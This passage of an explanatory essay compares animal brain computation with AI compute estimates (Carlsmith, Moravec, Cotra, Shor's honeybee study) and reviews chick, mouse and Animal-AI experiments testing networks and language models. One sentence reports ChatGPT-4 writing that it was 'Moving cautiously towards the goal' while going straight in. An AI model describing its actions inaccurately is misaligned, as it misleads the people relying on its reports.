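This is close to Carlsmith's own range for the human brain, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough, which is about the peak speed of a single H100. He thinks there is a less than 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed, partly because erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, so the brain's energy supply limits how much computing it can do.

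Carlsmith's figures are amounts of computation that would be enough with the right software, and better software might need far less. They also leave out memory. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich could not store all the synapse strengths in his brain simulation, which would have taken up about 10,000 terabytes, so his program had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step.

### Moravec's scale from insects to humans

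Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, used an earlier version of the method that avoided modelling neurons. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. It detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for one such detection, so matching the retina would take

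1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions per second

or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). Moravec took the brain to be 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gave 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second. An instruction is not exactly a FLOP, but the result is well inside Carlsmith's range.

Dividing by 10^11 neurons gives 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron. A housefly, with about 100,000 neurons, therefore comes out at 100 MIPS, the same as the computer in Navlab, a self-driving research vehicle of the 1990s. In Moravec (2003), *Robots, After All*, the scale became a timetable for robots:

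| Animal | MIPS | What robots with this much power would do | Expected by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guppy | 1,000 | Find their way reliably through unfamiliar buildings | 2013 |
| Lizard | 10,000 | Almost any simple chore, if programmed for it | 2020 |
| Mouse | 300,000 | Adapt and improve with training | 2033 |
| Monkey | 10 million | Learn quickly by rehearsing in a simulation | 2043 |
| Human | 300 million | Abstract and generalise | 2053 |

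Positions on this scale are not very stable. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that he first estimated the human brain at 10^12 operations per second by counting its switching operations. Extrapolating from the retina raised this to 10^13 when he scaled by number of neurons and 10^14 when he scaled by volume. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, he calls 1 MIPS "insect brainpower", a hundredth of his figure for a housefly. Under his 2003 rule of 50,000 MIPS per gram, a mouse brain of about half a gram would have 25,000 MIPS instead of 300,000.

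Moravec used chess to support his estimate of the human brain's computing power. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But he had no independent measurement of that share, so almost any result would have fitted his estimate. Cheap devices can now beat strong players, which suggests that Deep Blue's computing power reflected the inefficiency of 1997 chess programs more than the capacity of Kasparov's brain.

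Moravec's hardware forecast was roughly right. He expected machines with 10^14 operations per second to become cheap in the 2020s, and Carlsmith lists a chip with about that speed for roughly $10,000 in 2020. Whether suitable hardware would produce intelligent machines was a separate question. Moravec's adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, thought the computers of the 1970s were already powerful enough and the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. In an exchange with Moravec (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked why, if progress depends on the power of each researcher's computer, we shouldn't give supercomputers to a few researchers and fire the rest.

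### Cotra's forecast

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy used the human brain's computation to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution's. She assumed that a model using roughly as much computation as a human brain would probably be transformative if a developer could train it. Her central estimate was that running such a model would take 10^16 FLOP/s.

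Training a model takes much more computation than running it. The image classifier ResNet-152 needs about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much. Cotra estimated the training compute for a transformative model in several ways. One estimate assumed that the model learns from feedback within seconds, others assumed that the feedback takes much longer, and another was based on all the computation in animal brains over evolution. She weighted these estimates by how plausible she found them, then projected growth in spending, chip performance and the efficiency of algorithms. Her median estimate for when developers could afford the training was about 2050.

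Cotra also checked whether existing AI systems resembled animals whose brains do a similar amount of computation. According to *Biological Anchors*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, she found that DeepMind's system for playing the strategy game StarCraft used about as much computation as a honeybee and seemed about equally impressive. That comparison is subjective, because neither can do the other's tasks, such as playing StarCraft or finding flowers.

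### Honeybees and an image classifier

Cotra made a more testable claim about vision, that image models were about as capable as bees with a similar amount of computation. Eleni Shor, then an intern at Open Philanthropy, examined this claim in *How does bee learning compare with machine learning?* (2021), which she posted on LessWrong as guicost. She compared the two on sorting pictures into categories after seeing very few examples, because researchers had tested both on that task.

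For the bees, she used a 2004 experiment by Zhang and colleagues. Each bee flew into a small maze, where it saw a sample picture of a star-shaped flower, a round flower, a plant stem or a landscape. From the next chamber it could see four pictures, one of each kind, on a far wall. The tube beside the picture that matched the sample led to sugar water, and the first tube the bee landed on counted as its choice.

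During training, the correct picture was identical to the sample. After three days and about 80 rewarded visits each, the bees chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Zhang and colleagues then used four new pictures, and the correct one was in the same category as the sample but not identical to it. The bees again chose correctly about 60% of the time, although nobody had trained them to match categories.

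The researchers kept changing the position of the correct picture so that the bees could not memorise it. A control experiment in which all four pictures matched the sample showed that the bees could not find the sugar by smell. The bees received sugar for correct choices during the tests, and each made about 28 visits to the maze in the category test, so they could have learned during testing. To limit this, the researchers kept each test session to about two visits per bee and gave the bees more of the original training between sessions.

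Shor suspects that many of the bees' errors came from poor eyesight. The pictures were far away, and she estimates that each appeared to a bee at a resolution of 20 by 20 pixels. She therefore looked for an image model that works with small pictures and found the CIFAR-FS benchmark, whose pictures measure 32 by 32 pixels and cover 100 categories. In its hardest version, a model is given one labelled picture from each of five categories and sorts new pictures among them. Shor estimates that the bees' 60% with four choices is equivalent to about 55% with five. The models scored between 70% and 90%, and she chose the least accurate, a model from a 2019 paper by K. Lee and colleagues that scored 72.8%.

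To estimate the bee's computation, she used middle values from Carlsmith's ranges, assuming that bee neurons work like human ones. A honeybee has about a million neurons and a billion synapses:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10^9 × 0.3 × 10 | 3×10^9 FLOP/s |
| Neurons | 10^6 × 10^4 | 10^10 FLOP/s |
| Whole brain | sum of the two | 1.3×10^10 FLOP/s |
| Relevant third | 1.3×10^10 / 3 | 4×10^9 FLOP/s |
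| One choice | 4×10^9 × 5 seconds | 2×10^10 FLOP |

The relevant third is the mushroom bodies, a pair of structures that Shor assumes do most of the visual processing and learning. The five seconds are a guess. The paper implies that a visit lasted no more than about 30 seconds, and choosing a picture took only part of that time.

Shor estimated the model's computation from a similar network with 18 layers, which needs 5×10^8 FLOP for a picture of 112 by 112 pixels. She scaled this down to 12 layers and 32 by 32 pixels and got about 2×10^7 FLOP. By this estimate, the bee used a thousand times as much computation per choice as the model. Her scaling ignores differences in the width of the layers and in how early each network shrinks the image, so a direct count for the model could be much higher.

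The estimate for the bee is even less certain. With Carlsmith's lowest values throughout, a choice takes about 3×10^8 FLOP, 17 times as much as the model uses. With his highest, it takes 2×10^12 FLOP, 90,000 times as much as the model uses.

### Objections to the thousandfold difference

In a comment on Shor's post, Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, argued that the comparison favoured the model. Its designers had built it for one task, while a bee's visual system also has to detect movement and judge distance. Bees can probably handle a wider range of pictures as well, such as stylised drawings. A bee might also recognise the right picture and still fly to another one. If bees could classify 90% of the pictures correctly but acted on this only some of the time, a score of 60% would understate what they had learned. Shah roughly guessed that these considerations reduce the difference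 from a factor of 1,000 to a factor of 20.

Shor agrees that ignoring the rest of a bee's abilities probably biases the comparison more than anything else. She adds that bees do well with some abstract pictures. In a 1996 experiment, for example, they distinguished symmetrical shapes from asymmetrical ones with about 85% accuracy.

The bee's anatomy supports Shah's first objection. *Cognitive neuroscience and miniature brains* reports that the mushroom bodies receive information about smell, taste and touch as well as vision, so much of their activity may have nothing to do with the pictures. Carlsmith guessed that people use between 0.3% and 10% of their visual cortex to classify images. If the same shares applied to a bee's mushroom bodies, the central estimate of the difference would fall from 1,000-fold to between 3-fold and 100-fold. With the lowest estimate of the bee's brain compute,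 the difference could reverse.

The comparison also covers only the computation for one choice, and another commenter pointed out that a model uses most of its computation during training. Shor considers the bees much more sample-efficient, because they needed orders of magnitude fewer practice tasks than the model before they could handle new ones. Evolution may have given them a head start, though she doubts that it helped much with these pictures, since bees were no better with flowers than with landscapes. She suggests that a bee's learning during its life is more like GPT-3 learning from examples in its prompt than like training a network from scratch.

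Shor then put her result into Cotra's forecast. If machines need a thousand times less computation than brains, a transformative model might need only 10^10 to 10^14 FLOP/s. With all other assumptions unchanged, this moved Cotra's median date from about 2050 to about 2035. Shor advised against taking the 2035 date at face value and tentatively suggested 2045. Shah also got about 2045, using his factor of 20.

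### Why a parameter is not a synapse

People often compare brains and models by counting synapses and parameters, because both determine how strongly one unit affects another. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model has 1,600 times as many parameters as a bee has synapses, but about a sixtieth as many as a human has. A synapse and a parameter account for different amounts of computation, though. By Shor's middle values, imitating a synapse takes about 3 FLOP/s. When DeepSeek-V4 writes 30 tokens a second, each active parameter accounts for about 60 FLOP/s, and the parameters in its idle experts account for none.

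Networks can also reuse parameters. An image model of the type Shor studied applies the same small set of parameters to every part of a picture, whereas a brain needs separate synapses for each part of the visual field. A model's parameters stop changing after training, but an animal's synapses keep changing as it learns.

Neurons may do much more than add up signals. A commenter on Shor's post cites research in which imitating a single cortical neuron took an artificial network of five to eight layers, with up to 256 units each. Five fully connected layers of that width have about 260,000 parameters. Running them a thousand times a second would take about 5×10^8 FLOP/s, 500 times Carlsmith's highest figure for a neuron. A simpler program might reproduce the behaviour that matters, and a bee's neurons may be simpler than cortical ones, but the example shows that an estimate based on counting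 synapses can miss much of the computation in a neuron.

The table therefore lists computation and power as well:

| | Honeybee | Mouse | DeepSeek-V4, larger version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses or parameters | 1 billion synapses | 300 billion synapses | 1.6 trillion parameters |
| Computation while running | 1.3×10^10 FLOP/s | 3×10^11 instructions per second | 3×10^12 FLOP/s at 30 tokens per second |
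| Computation over a lifetime or in training | 5×10^16 FLOP | 2×10^19 instructions | 9×10^24 FLOP |
| Power | 10 microwatts | 7 milliwatts | 30 kilowatts |

The bee's synapse count and running computation come from Shor, and the mouse's running computation comes from Moravec. The mouse's synapse count follows from Moravec's assumptions that a synapse stores one byte and that a brain has one megabyte of memory for every MIPS. The lifetime figures assume six weeks for a bee and two years for a mouse. The power figures for both animals scale down a human brain's roughly 20 watts by brain size.

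DeepSeek's report gives the number of parameters, and the model's training compute can be calculated from C = 6ND. Storing the parameters at one byte each takes about 20 H100 chips. Amazon's New Carlisle site needs about 1.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At that rate, the 20 chips would need about 30 kilowatts, though they can serve many users at once.

### What such rough estimates can settle

Despite the uncertainty, a comparison can be conclusive when the amounts of computation differ by several orders of magnitude. Carlsmith's ranges imply between 2×10^8 and 10^12 FLOP/s for a bee, so DeepSeek-V4, at 3×10^12 FLOP/s, uses more computation than even the highest estimate for a bee. Scaling his human range by number of synapses gives between 3×10^10 and 3×10^14 FLOP/s for a mouse. DeepSeek-V4 falls in the middle of that range, so this method cannot determine whether it uses more computation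 than a mouse.

More fundamentally, the conversion rate between brain and machine computation depends on the task. A person's brain uses a couple of quadrillion FLOP to add two six-digit numbers, while a computer uses one. For matching pictures, Shor estimates a ratio of a thousand to one. Moravec attributed the difference to evolution, which had hundreds of millions of years to improve perception and movement but hardly any time to improve arithmetic. If he is right, the abilities animals have had longest should be the last that machines match, even when the machines have more than enough computing power.

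Events have mostly gone that way, though not in the order Moravec predicted. In *Rise of the Robots*, published in Scientific American, he predicted robots with lizard-like abilities for 2010, a date he later moved to 2020. Computers easily passed 10,000 MIPS, but in 2020 there was still no robot that could do almost any simple chore asked of it. He expected abstract reasoning to come last, after the abilities of mice and monkeys, but language models learned to solve research-level mathematics while LeCun was still asking why no robot could clear a dinner table. So far, whether a machine has more computing power than an animal's brain has been a poor guide to whether it can do what the animal does.

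Cotra's approach has a better record, because it used brain compute only to estimate the total computation needed and predicted steady progress as computation grew. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a review on Astral Codex Ten, credits her with anticipating the rapid growth in data centres and the continued gains from scaling. According to the review, a date in the 2050s for transformative AI is no longer plausible, but this judgement is based on newer forecasts, since transformative AI has not yet arrived.

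According to the review, the main error was about algorithms. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would make computation about 30% more effective each year, while later estimates suggest 200%. Her main evidence came from a much-studied image benchmark on which the compute needed for a fixed score had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 70% a year. She lowered that figure because she expected slower progress on a transformative task. She also made a smaller error about computing power, and together her assumptions gave 3.6-fold annual growth in effective compute instead of 10.7-fold. Over six years, effective compute would grow about 2,200-fold at her rate and 1.5 million-fold at the higher rate, a difference of nearly 700-fold.

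Faster growth in training compute also means that errors in estimates of brain compute change the predicted date of human-level AI by fewer years. If the training compute needed is proportional to brain compute, Carlsmith's 10,000-fold range corresponds to about seven years of growth at 3.6-fold a year, or about four years at 10.7-fold. When a researcher using the name John Crox put the newer growth rates into an updated version of Cotra's model, its estimate for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

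## Chicks, mice and machines given the same experience or task

Estimates of brain compute don't measure sample efficiency, which is how much experience an animal needs before it can do something. To measure it, researchers have to control what an animal sees, or give an animal and a machine the same task. The main experiments of this kind use newborn chicks and adult mice. In the chick experiments, the machines do about as well as the animals, while one of the mouse experiments found a large gap between mice and machines.

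### Chicks raised with a single object

Chicks can walk on the day they hatch and don't need a parent, so researchers can control everything they see from the start, a method known as controlled rearing. Young primates, rodents and pigeons need a parent, and Wood and Wood (2015) point out in *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition* that a caregiver could affect how these animals learn to see.

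In 2013, Justin Wood published an experiment with 35 chicks. They hatched in darkness, and he wore night-vision goggles to move each one to its own white plastic chamber, 66 cm long and 42 cm wide, with a screen at either end. For the first week, the only object in the chamber was a virtual one, shown on one screen, that turned back and forth through 60 degrees every six seconds. Newly hatched chicks imprint on a prominent object and then try to stay near it.

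For 20 minutes of every hour in the second week, one screen showed the chick's own object and the other showed an unfamiliar one. The chick passed a trial if it spent more time near its own object. Wood used 12 ranges of views, 11 of them new to the chick, and tested each range 14 times. Turning one of these objects can change its image more than replacing it with the other object, so a chick could not succeed just by comparing pictures. The chicks recognised their object from the familiar range and from all 11 new ones.

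At the time, this seemed to show clearly that animals needed far fewer examples than machines. Lee, Pak and Wood (2021) noted in *Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks* that machines typically need thousands to millions of labelled pictures to learn to recognise objects, while a chick needs to see one object from a few angles.

### Networks trained in a copy of the chamber

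However, one object can provide many pictures. In *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023) rebuilt the chamber in a video game engine and moved a virtual chick through it with a camera on its head. The chick walked to a random spot while facing the object, turned its head in all directions for about ten seconds, and set off again. The camera took ten pictures a second, each 64 by 64 pixels, for a total of 80,000 for each of the four rearing conditions in the 2013 experiment.

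The researchers used these pictures to train vision transformers. This kind of network cuts a picture into patches and has to learn from data which patches to combine, since its design doesn't assume that neighbouring patches belong together. The training used the timing of the pictures instead of labels. It made the network's internal descriptions of pictures taken within 300 milliseconds of each other more alike, and those of other pictures less alike. Because the object turns slowly, the network gradually learns to describe different views of it similarly.

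For the test, the team stopped the training and added a simple classifier that used the network's description to identify which of the two objects was in view. The classifier did need labelled pictures. With labels from 11 of the 12 view ranges, all but the smallest of the four networks clearly matched or beat the chicks on the remaining range. The networks still did about as well as the chicks when the labels came from only one range. The team concluded that vision transformers need no more data than newborn chicks.

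*Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) extended this to convolutional networks, which have some knowledge of space built in because they apply the same small filters to every part of a picture. Five training methods, each with 10,000 pictures, gave accuracies between 68.5% and 82.6%, where guessing gives 50%. A smaller network with 10 layers reached 88.9%. Networks that learned from the order of the pictures also tended to do worse on the same views as the chicks, which makes it more likely that both relied on similar features.

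### What the classifier adds

These accuracies overstate what the networks learned from their one object, because the classifier trained on labelled pictures of both objects. The chicks received no labels and saw the second object only in the tests. Even an untrained 34-layer convolutional network, with random parameters, scored 76.1% with the classifier.

Pandey and colleagues also trained networks on video from cameras that human adults wore during everyday activities. These networks did about as well as those trained in the chamber, although they had never seen the chick's object. So the test mostly measures whether a network has features useful for telling shapes apart, not whether it remembers a particular object, as an imprinted chick does.

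Two other results are better evidence of learning. A convolutional network with only four layers scored 52.5% before training, which is close to guessing, and 77.2% after. In the 2023 study, Pandey and colleagues also replaced the classifier with a part that learned, without labels, to redraw the pictures of the chick's object. They counted an answer as correct if the network redrew that object with less error than the unfamiliar one. This is much closer to what the chick did, and the network scored 62.1%, which is reliably but only slightly better than guessing.

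### How many pictures a chick sees

In 2024, Pandey and colleagues roughly compared how much experience the chicks and models had, using a theory that brains learn in steps of about 100 milliseconds. If each step counts as one picture, a chick that is awake half the time sees around 430,000 pictures on its first day and 3 million in its first week. The models' 80,000 pictures correspond to about four hours of a chick's life, including sleep, so by this estimate the models had far less experience than the chicks.

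But the models went through their pictures 100 times, processing 8 million in all, more than twice the chick's total for the week. Brains also replay past experience, so it isn't obvious which count is fairer. The chick's 3 million pictures also aren't 3 million separate lessons, because they show the same white room and the same slowly turning object. Pandey and colleagues say they matched the surroundings instead of the number of pictures because there is no established way to compare such numbers.

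A more serious problem is that Wood tested the chicks only after a full week, and they may have needed much less time to learn. Comparing sample efficiency requires knowing how performance improves with experience in both learners, and the experiment measured this only for the machines. The best convolutional network stopped improving at around 20,000 pictures, or about half an hour of looking. The study therefore shows that a machine can learn something similar from the same surroundings, but not which of the two learns faster.

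The virtual chick also followed a script that kept the object in the middle of its view as it walked, whereas a real chick has to choose where to go and what to look at. This difference could favour either chick, since the script guarantees good views but the real chick can look longer at whatever it hasn't yet worked out.

### Mice, agents and a robot predator

Han, Espinosa and colleagues (2025), in *Of Mice and Machines*, compared behaviour rather than recognition. Eight thirsty mice had to cross a hexagonal arena almost three metres wide to reach water, while a robot hunted them among obstacles. When the robot saw a mouse, it drove to that spot; otherwise it searched places it couldn't see. If it came within 27.5 cm, it blasted the mouse with air. The researchers trained reinforcement-learning agents in a simulation of the arena, with a reward of +1 for reaching the goal uncaught and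 −1 for a blast. The agents used TDMPC-2, a method that learns to predict the results of its actions and plans a few steps ahead. Like the mice, they could locate the predator only when it was in view.

The mice reached the goal uncaught in 86% of trials and the agents in about 80%. Mice visited 77% of the arena, while the agents explored 21.3%. About 70% of the mice's routes followed the walls, and the mice waited near the entrance and behind obstacles when they couldn't see the robot. The agents never followed the walls and headed straight for the goal. After one air blast, a mouse avoided the robot from then on, but an agent typically needed several blasts before it changed its behaviour.

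Han and colleagues describe this as a lack of self-preservation, but the agents' haste made sense given the reward. They needed 7.1 steps per trial on average and the mice needed 14.0. Suppose that every failure is a capture and that a capture costs k times as much as a drink is worth. The average return per step is then

agents: (0.80 − 0.20k) / 7.1

mice: (0.86 − 0.14k) / 14.0

With k = 1, the value in the simulation, the agents earn 0.085 per step and the mice 0.051. The mice's strategy scores higher only when k is above about 2.8. The researchers gave water and air blasts equal values because both are mild, but a mouse probably doesn't see an approaching robot as mild, since capture in the wild means death. Part of the difference in caution therefore comes from the agents and mice having different goals, and only the number of blasts needed is direct evidence about sample efficiency.

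### Making the agents more cautious

Han and colleagues made two changes to the agents. Agents of this kind store their experiences and train on them repeatedly, and the first change multiplied the penalty in every stored bad experience by 200. The agents then took more varied routes and followed the walls more, but they still didn't wait at the entrance.

The second addition lowered the value of situations in which a wrong move would be costly. The agent estimates Q, the total future reward it can expect from each possible action. In ordinary training, the value it learns for an action is the immediate reward r plus the Q of the best next action, slightly discounted by a factor γ. The researchers subtracted a penalty:

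target = r + γ × (Q − α × variance of Q across all possible actions)

α sets the strength of the penalty. In an invented example, three possible actions are all worth 0.6 in a quiet corner, but 0.9, 0 and −0.9 in a spot near the predator. An ordinary agent prefers the second spot because its best action there is worth 0.9. With α = 1, the variance of 0.54 there reduces that value to 0.36, so the agent prefers the corner. An earlier method, which penalised every surprising event, had not led agents to wait, perhaps because it also discouraged sudden escapes to safety.

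With both additions the agents looked much more like mice:

| Measure | Mice | Standard agent | Modified agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the places mice visited | does not apply | 20.9% | 86.1% |
| Trials that began with a wait | 27.7% | 0% | 32.4% |
| Steps per trial | 14.0 | 7.1 | 13.9 |

By the first measure, the additions closed about four fifths of the gap. But the overlap shows only whether agents and mice went to the same places, not how often or why, and the modified agents still used the middle of the arena more than mice did. The agents' behaviour was also sensitive to the strength of the penalty. Most importantly, the researchers had watched the mice first and designed the additions to imitate them, so the agents' caution was built in rather than learned from less experience.

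The team also gave ChatGPT-4 a picture of the arena and a neutral description of the task, and let it control the simulated mouse. It too went straight in, while writing that it was "Moving cautiously towards the goal". Cost limited this test to a few trials, and the model belongs to a 2023 generation, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

### The Mouse vs. AI competition

In the other mouse experiment the goal was simple, and the machines did very well. *Mouse vs. AI* (Schneider, Canzano and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, based on a task that mice had already performed. Each mouse ran on a floating foam ball with its head held still, while three screens showed it a virtual landscape with trees, grass and moving shadows. A grey target appeared up to 30 degrees to the left or right, 0.77 metres away for experienced mice. The mouse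 earned a drop of water if it reached the target within five seconds. The AI agents saw the same landscape as greyscale images of 86 by 155 pixels and controlled the same three kinds of movement.

Competitors could train their agents in clear conditions and in fog. The organisers then tested the agents in both conditions and under three disturbances they had kept secret. The score was the average of the mean success rate and the success rate in the worst condition.

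Mice became experts, with at least 70% success at full distance, after about 13 sessions of some 20 minutes each, or a little over four hours of practice. According to the competition's website, Mouse vs AI, their success dropped only modestly when the researchers degraded the view. The organisers' first agents often failed in such conditions, and the organisers concluded that mice were clearly more robust.

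The winning team's results reverse that impression. Pham, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating Simply, Aligning Deeply*, report these scores:

| Network | Mean success | Worst condition | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, with gating and normalisation | 96.8% | 94.0% | 95.4% |
| Two layers, with gating | 95.6% | 88.0% | 91.8% |
| Two layers | 94.2% | 89.0% | 91.6% |
| ResNet, 4 layers | 91.4% | 84.0% | 87.7% |
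| ResNet, 24 layers | 81.0% | 51.0% | 66.0% |
| ResNet, 4 layers, with altered training pictures | 72.6% | 47.0% | 59.8% |

Even in its worst condition, the best agent scored far above the 70% at which a mouse counted as an expert. This doesn't mean that the agent sees better, because a mouse can miss the five-second limit by running slowly or no longer being thirsty. A fairer measure of robustness is how far each one's score drops from its own normal level, and the agent's drop was also small.

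The winning agent trained for 1.75 million steps. If each step lasts 0.02 to 0.1 seconds, that is 10 to 50 hours of practice, or two to twelve times as much as a mouse needed. But the agent started from random parameters, while the mice were adults that had been seeing and walking for months.

### Why the small network was more robust

Pham and colleagues give three reasons why the small network succeeded. It has too little capacity to memorise how the landscape looked in training, so it has to rely on features that survive a change in the view. Finding a grey target also doesn't require the many processing stages that help a network distinguish hundreds of kinds of object. And deep networks often train unstably with reinforcement learning, so some may have learned the task badly. The 24-layer network's mean of 81% fits this third explanation as well as the first.

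Normalisation added the most, 3.6 points on top of gating. It rescales each picture by the running average and spread of brightness, so that the rest of the network receives a more normal picture when a scene is darker or paler. Training on pictures with artificial rain, night and colour changes made the four-layer ResNet perform much worse, possibly because the changes were unlike anything in the test.

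A second part of the competition tested whether networks that learn the task come to resemble a mouse's brain. While expert mice performed the task, Schneider and colleagues used a microscope to record neurons that light up when active. They gave competitors sample recordings of 19,746 neurons from three mice and withheld recordings of more than 50,000. They fed each network the video a mouse had seen and measured how well a weighted sum of the network's internal signals predicted each neuron's activity.

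Here a deeper network, with 17.8 million parameters, had the highest average correlation, at 0.152, compared with 0.145 for the 1.4-million-parameter network from the first part. Pham and colleagues see this as a sign that the visual cortex needs a rich hierarchy of features, but the difference is tiny. A correlation of 0.15 explains only about 2% of the variation in a neuron's activity, though some of the rest is noise or reflects the mouse's movements. The deep network had already reached 0.147 after 60,000 training steps and gained very little from a million more, so learning to forage well evidently did little to make its activity more like that of the mouse's neurons.

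### Whether innate structure explains both results

The case for innate knowledge in object recognition has weakened, although evolution has prepared chicks and mice for their tasks and one might expect machines to lag behind both. Wood argued in 2013 that a newborn brain already has the machinery to recognise objects from any angle. He and his co-authors withdrew this claim in Pandey and colleagues' 2024 study, because a general learning system could acquire the ability from the same views as the chicks. Their result shows that learning could be enough, but it doesn't show that chicks acquire the ability that way.

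The chicks' failures suggest that they learn to recognise objects. If the first object moves too fast or jerkily, chicks later fail to recognise it from new angles. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* reports that chicks recognised objects with surfaces but not line drawings of the same objects. An inborn ability to recognise shapes should not depend so much on what the chick sees first.

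Other evidence points the opposite way. *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024), a study of 16 chicks in similar chambers, found that chicks keep treating hidden objects as still existing even when their experience contradicts this. The expectation therefore probably doesn't come from ordinary experience after hatching.

The chick's expectation that a hidden object will reappear could still have come from learning before hatching. Waves of spontaneous activity cross an animal's retina before it has seen anything. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026), in *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, simulated these waves with settings for chicks and trained vision transformers on up to 160,000 pictures of them. As in newborn animals, the early layers became sensitive to edges, and the later ones became sensitive to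 shapes and responded to larger parts of the picture. None of this was present before training. But the chick's genes build the retina that makes the waves, so in a sense the chick inherits its first training data. The experiment also covers only edges and shapes, and detecting those is much simpler than expecting a hidden object to reappear.

Innate structure is a better explanation for the mice's caution. No animal can learn from its own death that predators kill, so if mice act as though capture were far worse than a puff of air, that behavior probably comes from natural selection. Han and colleagues also attribute the difference to evolution. Their first addition, a higher penalty, partly supports this because it was enough to make agents follow the walls more, without any better way of learning. The agents waited only after a further change in how they evaluated uncertain situations.

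Chicks also have a built-in motive. Wood's test works only because the chicks want to be near the object they imprinted on, while the machines needed a classifier or a scoring rule to turn what they had learned into a choice. This difference would reconcile the two sets of results. A general learning system can pick up much of what an animal sees, but it doesn't acquire the animal's fears and attachments from the same experience, so people have to supply them through the reward.

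The mouse experiment can't confirm this, because its mice were not newborn and may have learned some of their caution earlier in life. Controlling everything mice experience from birth is impractical because they need their mothers. Chicks would be better subjects. If chicks that had never seen anything move towards them avoided a robot after a single air blast, while agents trained on the same views needed several, experience could not explain the difference.

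## Animal cognition tests given to AI agents and language models

The chick and mouse experiments each used machines trained for a single task. Researchers can also give one AI system a series of tests adapted from animal research. They first tested agents trained by reinforcement learning in a simulated arena called Animal-AI, and later tested language models in the same arena and in mazes drawn with text characters.

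### The Animal-AI arena

The arena is a square 40 units wide, and the agent is a ball one unit across. Green and yellow balls are food, and bigger ones earn more points. If the agent touches a red ball or enters a red zone, it loses points and the attempt ends. The score also falls steadily with time, so shorter routes score higher. Depending on the test, the arena may contain opaque or transparent walls, ramps, tunnels, and blocks that the agent can push.

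In 2019, more than 60 entrants built agents for this arena in a competition called the Animal-AI Olympics. *A Little Less Conversation, a Little More Action, Please* (Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues, 2024) reports that the organisers kept the tests secret until the developers had submitted their agents, so the agents faced problems they had never practised. The 300 tests had three variants each, making 900 tasks, arranged in ten levels of roughly increasing difficulty.

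### A detour and a hidden ball

Suppose a detour test puts food 10 units in front of the agent, behind a transparent wall. The wall extends 3 units to the agent's left and 12 units to its right. An agent that heads straight for the food gets stuck against the wall. To succeed, it has to turn away from food it can see, go round the left end of the wall and turn back towards the food.

An agent could also get there without planning. It might go towards anything green and turn a little whenever it stops moving, which would eventually take it past the end of the wall. Researchers can make this method fail by bending the ends of the wall towards the agent, so that small turns keep leading it back into a dead end. They can also record whether it first turns towards the nearer end.

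Object permanence is the understanding that a hidden object still exists. To test it, researchers might roll a ball behind the left of two opaque walls and then let the agent move. An agent that keeps track of the ball goes behind the left wall first. But an agent that searches behind both walls also finds the ball, so the researchers have to count how often the agent picks the correct wall first over many trials and compare that with the 50% expected from guessing.

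Even an agent whose first choices are all correct may just be going to where it last saw green. This strategy fails if something moves the food while it is hidden, for example inside a container. Such a test can create new problems, though. Voudouris and colleagues describe dogs that failed one because the empty container distracted them.

### Language models in the arena

Mecattaf and colleagues connected Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to the arena without any special training. Each model received a picture of the arena and a number for its remaining health, wrote out its reasoning, and gave a command. Go(10) moved the agent about ten units forward, and Turn(-90) turned it a quarter circle to the left. The model had access to earlier pictures and commands from the same task, but to nothing from previous tasks.

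The researchers used 40 tasks, four from each level, and ran each task three times with each model. They compared the models with 59 children aged 6 to 10, who had done the same tasks in an earlier study, and with the ten best agents from the 2019 competition. The tests came from animal research, but no animals took them, so the results cannot rank a model against any species.

| Level | What the agent has to do | How the language models did |
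|---|---|---|
| 1 | Go to food in a large arena | Some successes |
| 2 | Choose the more valuable food | Some successes |
| 3 | Get round or over obstacles | Very few successes, like the competition agents |
| 4 | Reach food without touching anything harmful | Very few successes |
| 5 | Work out where unseen food must be, or knock it off a ledge | Occasional successes |
| 6 | Do earlier tasks in differently coloured surroundings | Occasional successes |
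| 7 | Carry on when the lights go out | Few or no successes |
| 8 | Find food hidden behind obstacles | Occasional successes, like the competition agents |
| 9 | Tell larger numbers of food items from smaller ones | Very few successes, like the competition agents |
| 10 | Use a tool to get food | Very few successes, like the competition agents |

The models did not beat the competition agents at any level, and the children did better than the models at every level. On levels 4, 5, 9 and 10, however, the middle half of the children's scores overlapped with the models' very low scores, so at least a quarter of the children did no better than a model. Each level had only four different tasks, so small differences mean little.

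The children had watched a two-minute video about the game before playing. Mecattaf and colleagues gave the models something similar, a solved practice level with pictures and commands, and repeated levels 1 to 3. The practice level made no consistent difference. Gemini did worse on levels 2 and 3, while GPT-4o improved on both. On level 3, GPT-4o reached the range of the better competition agents and the weaker children.

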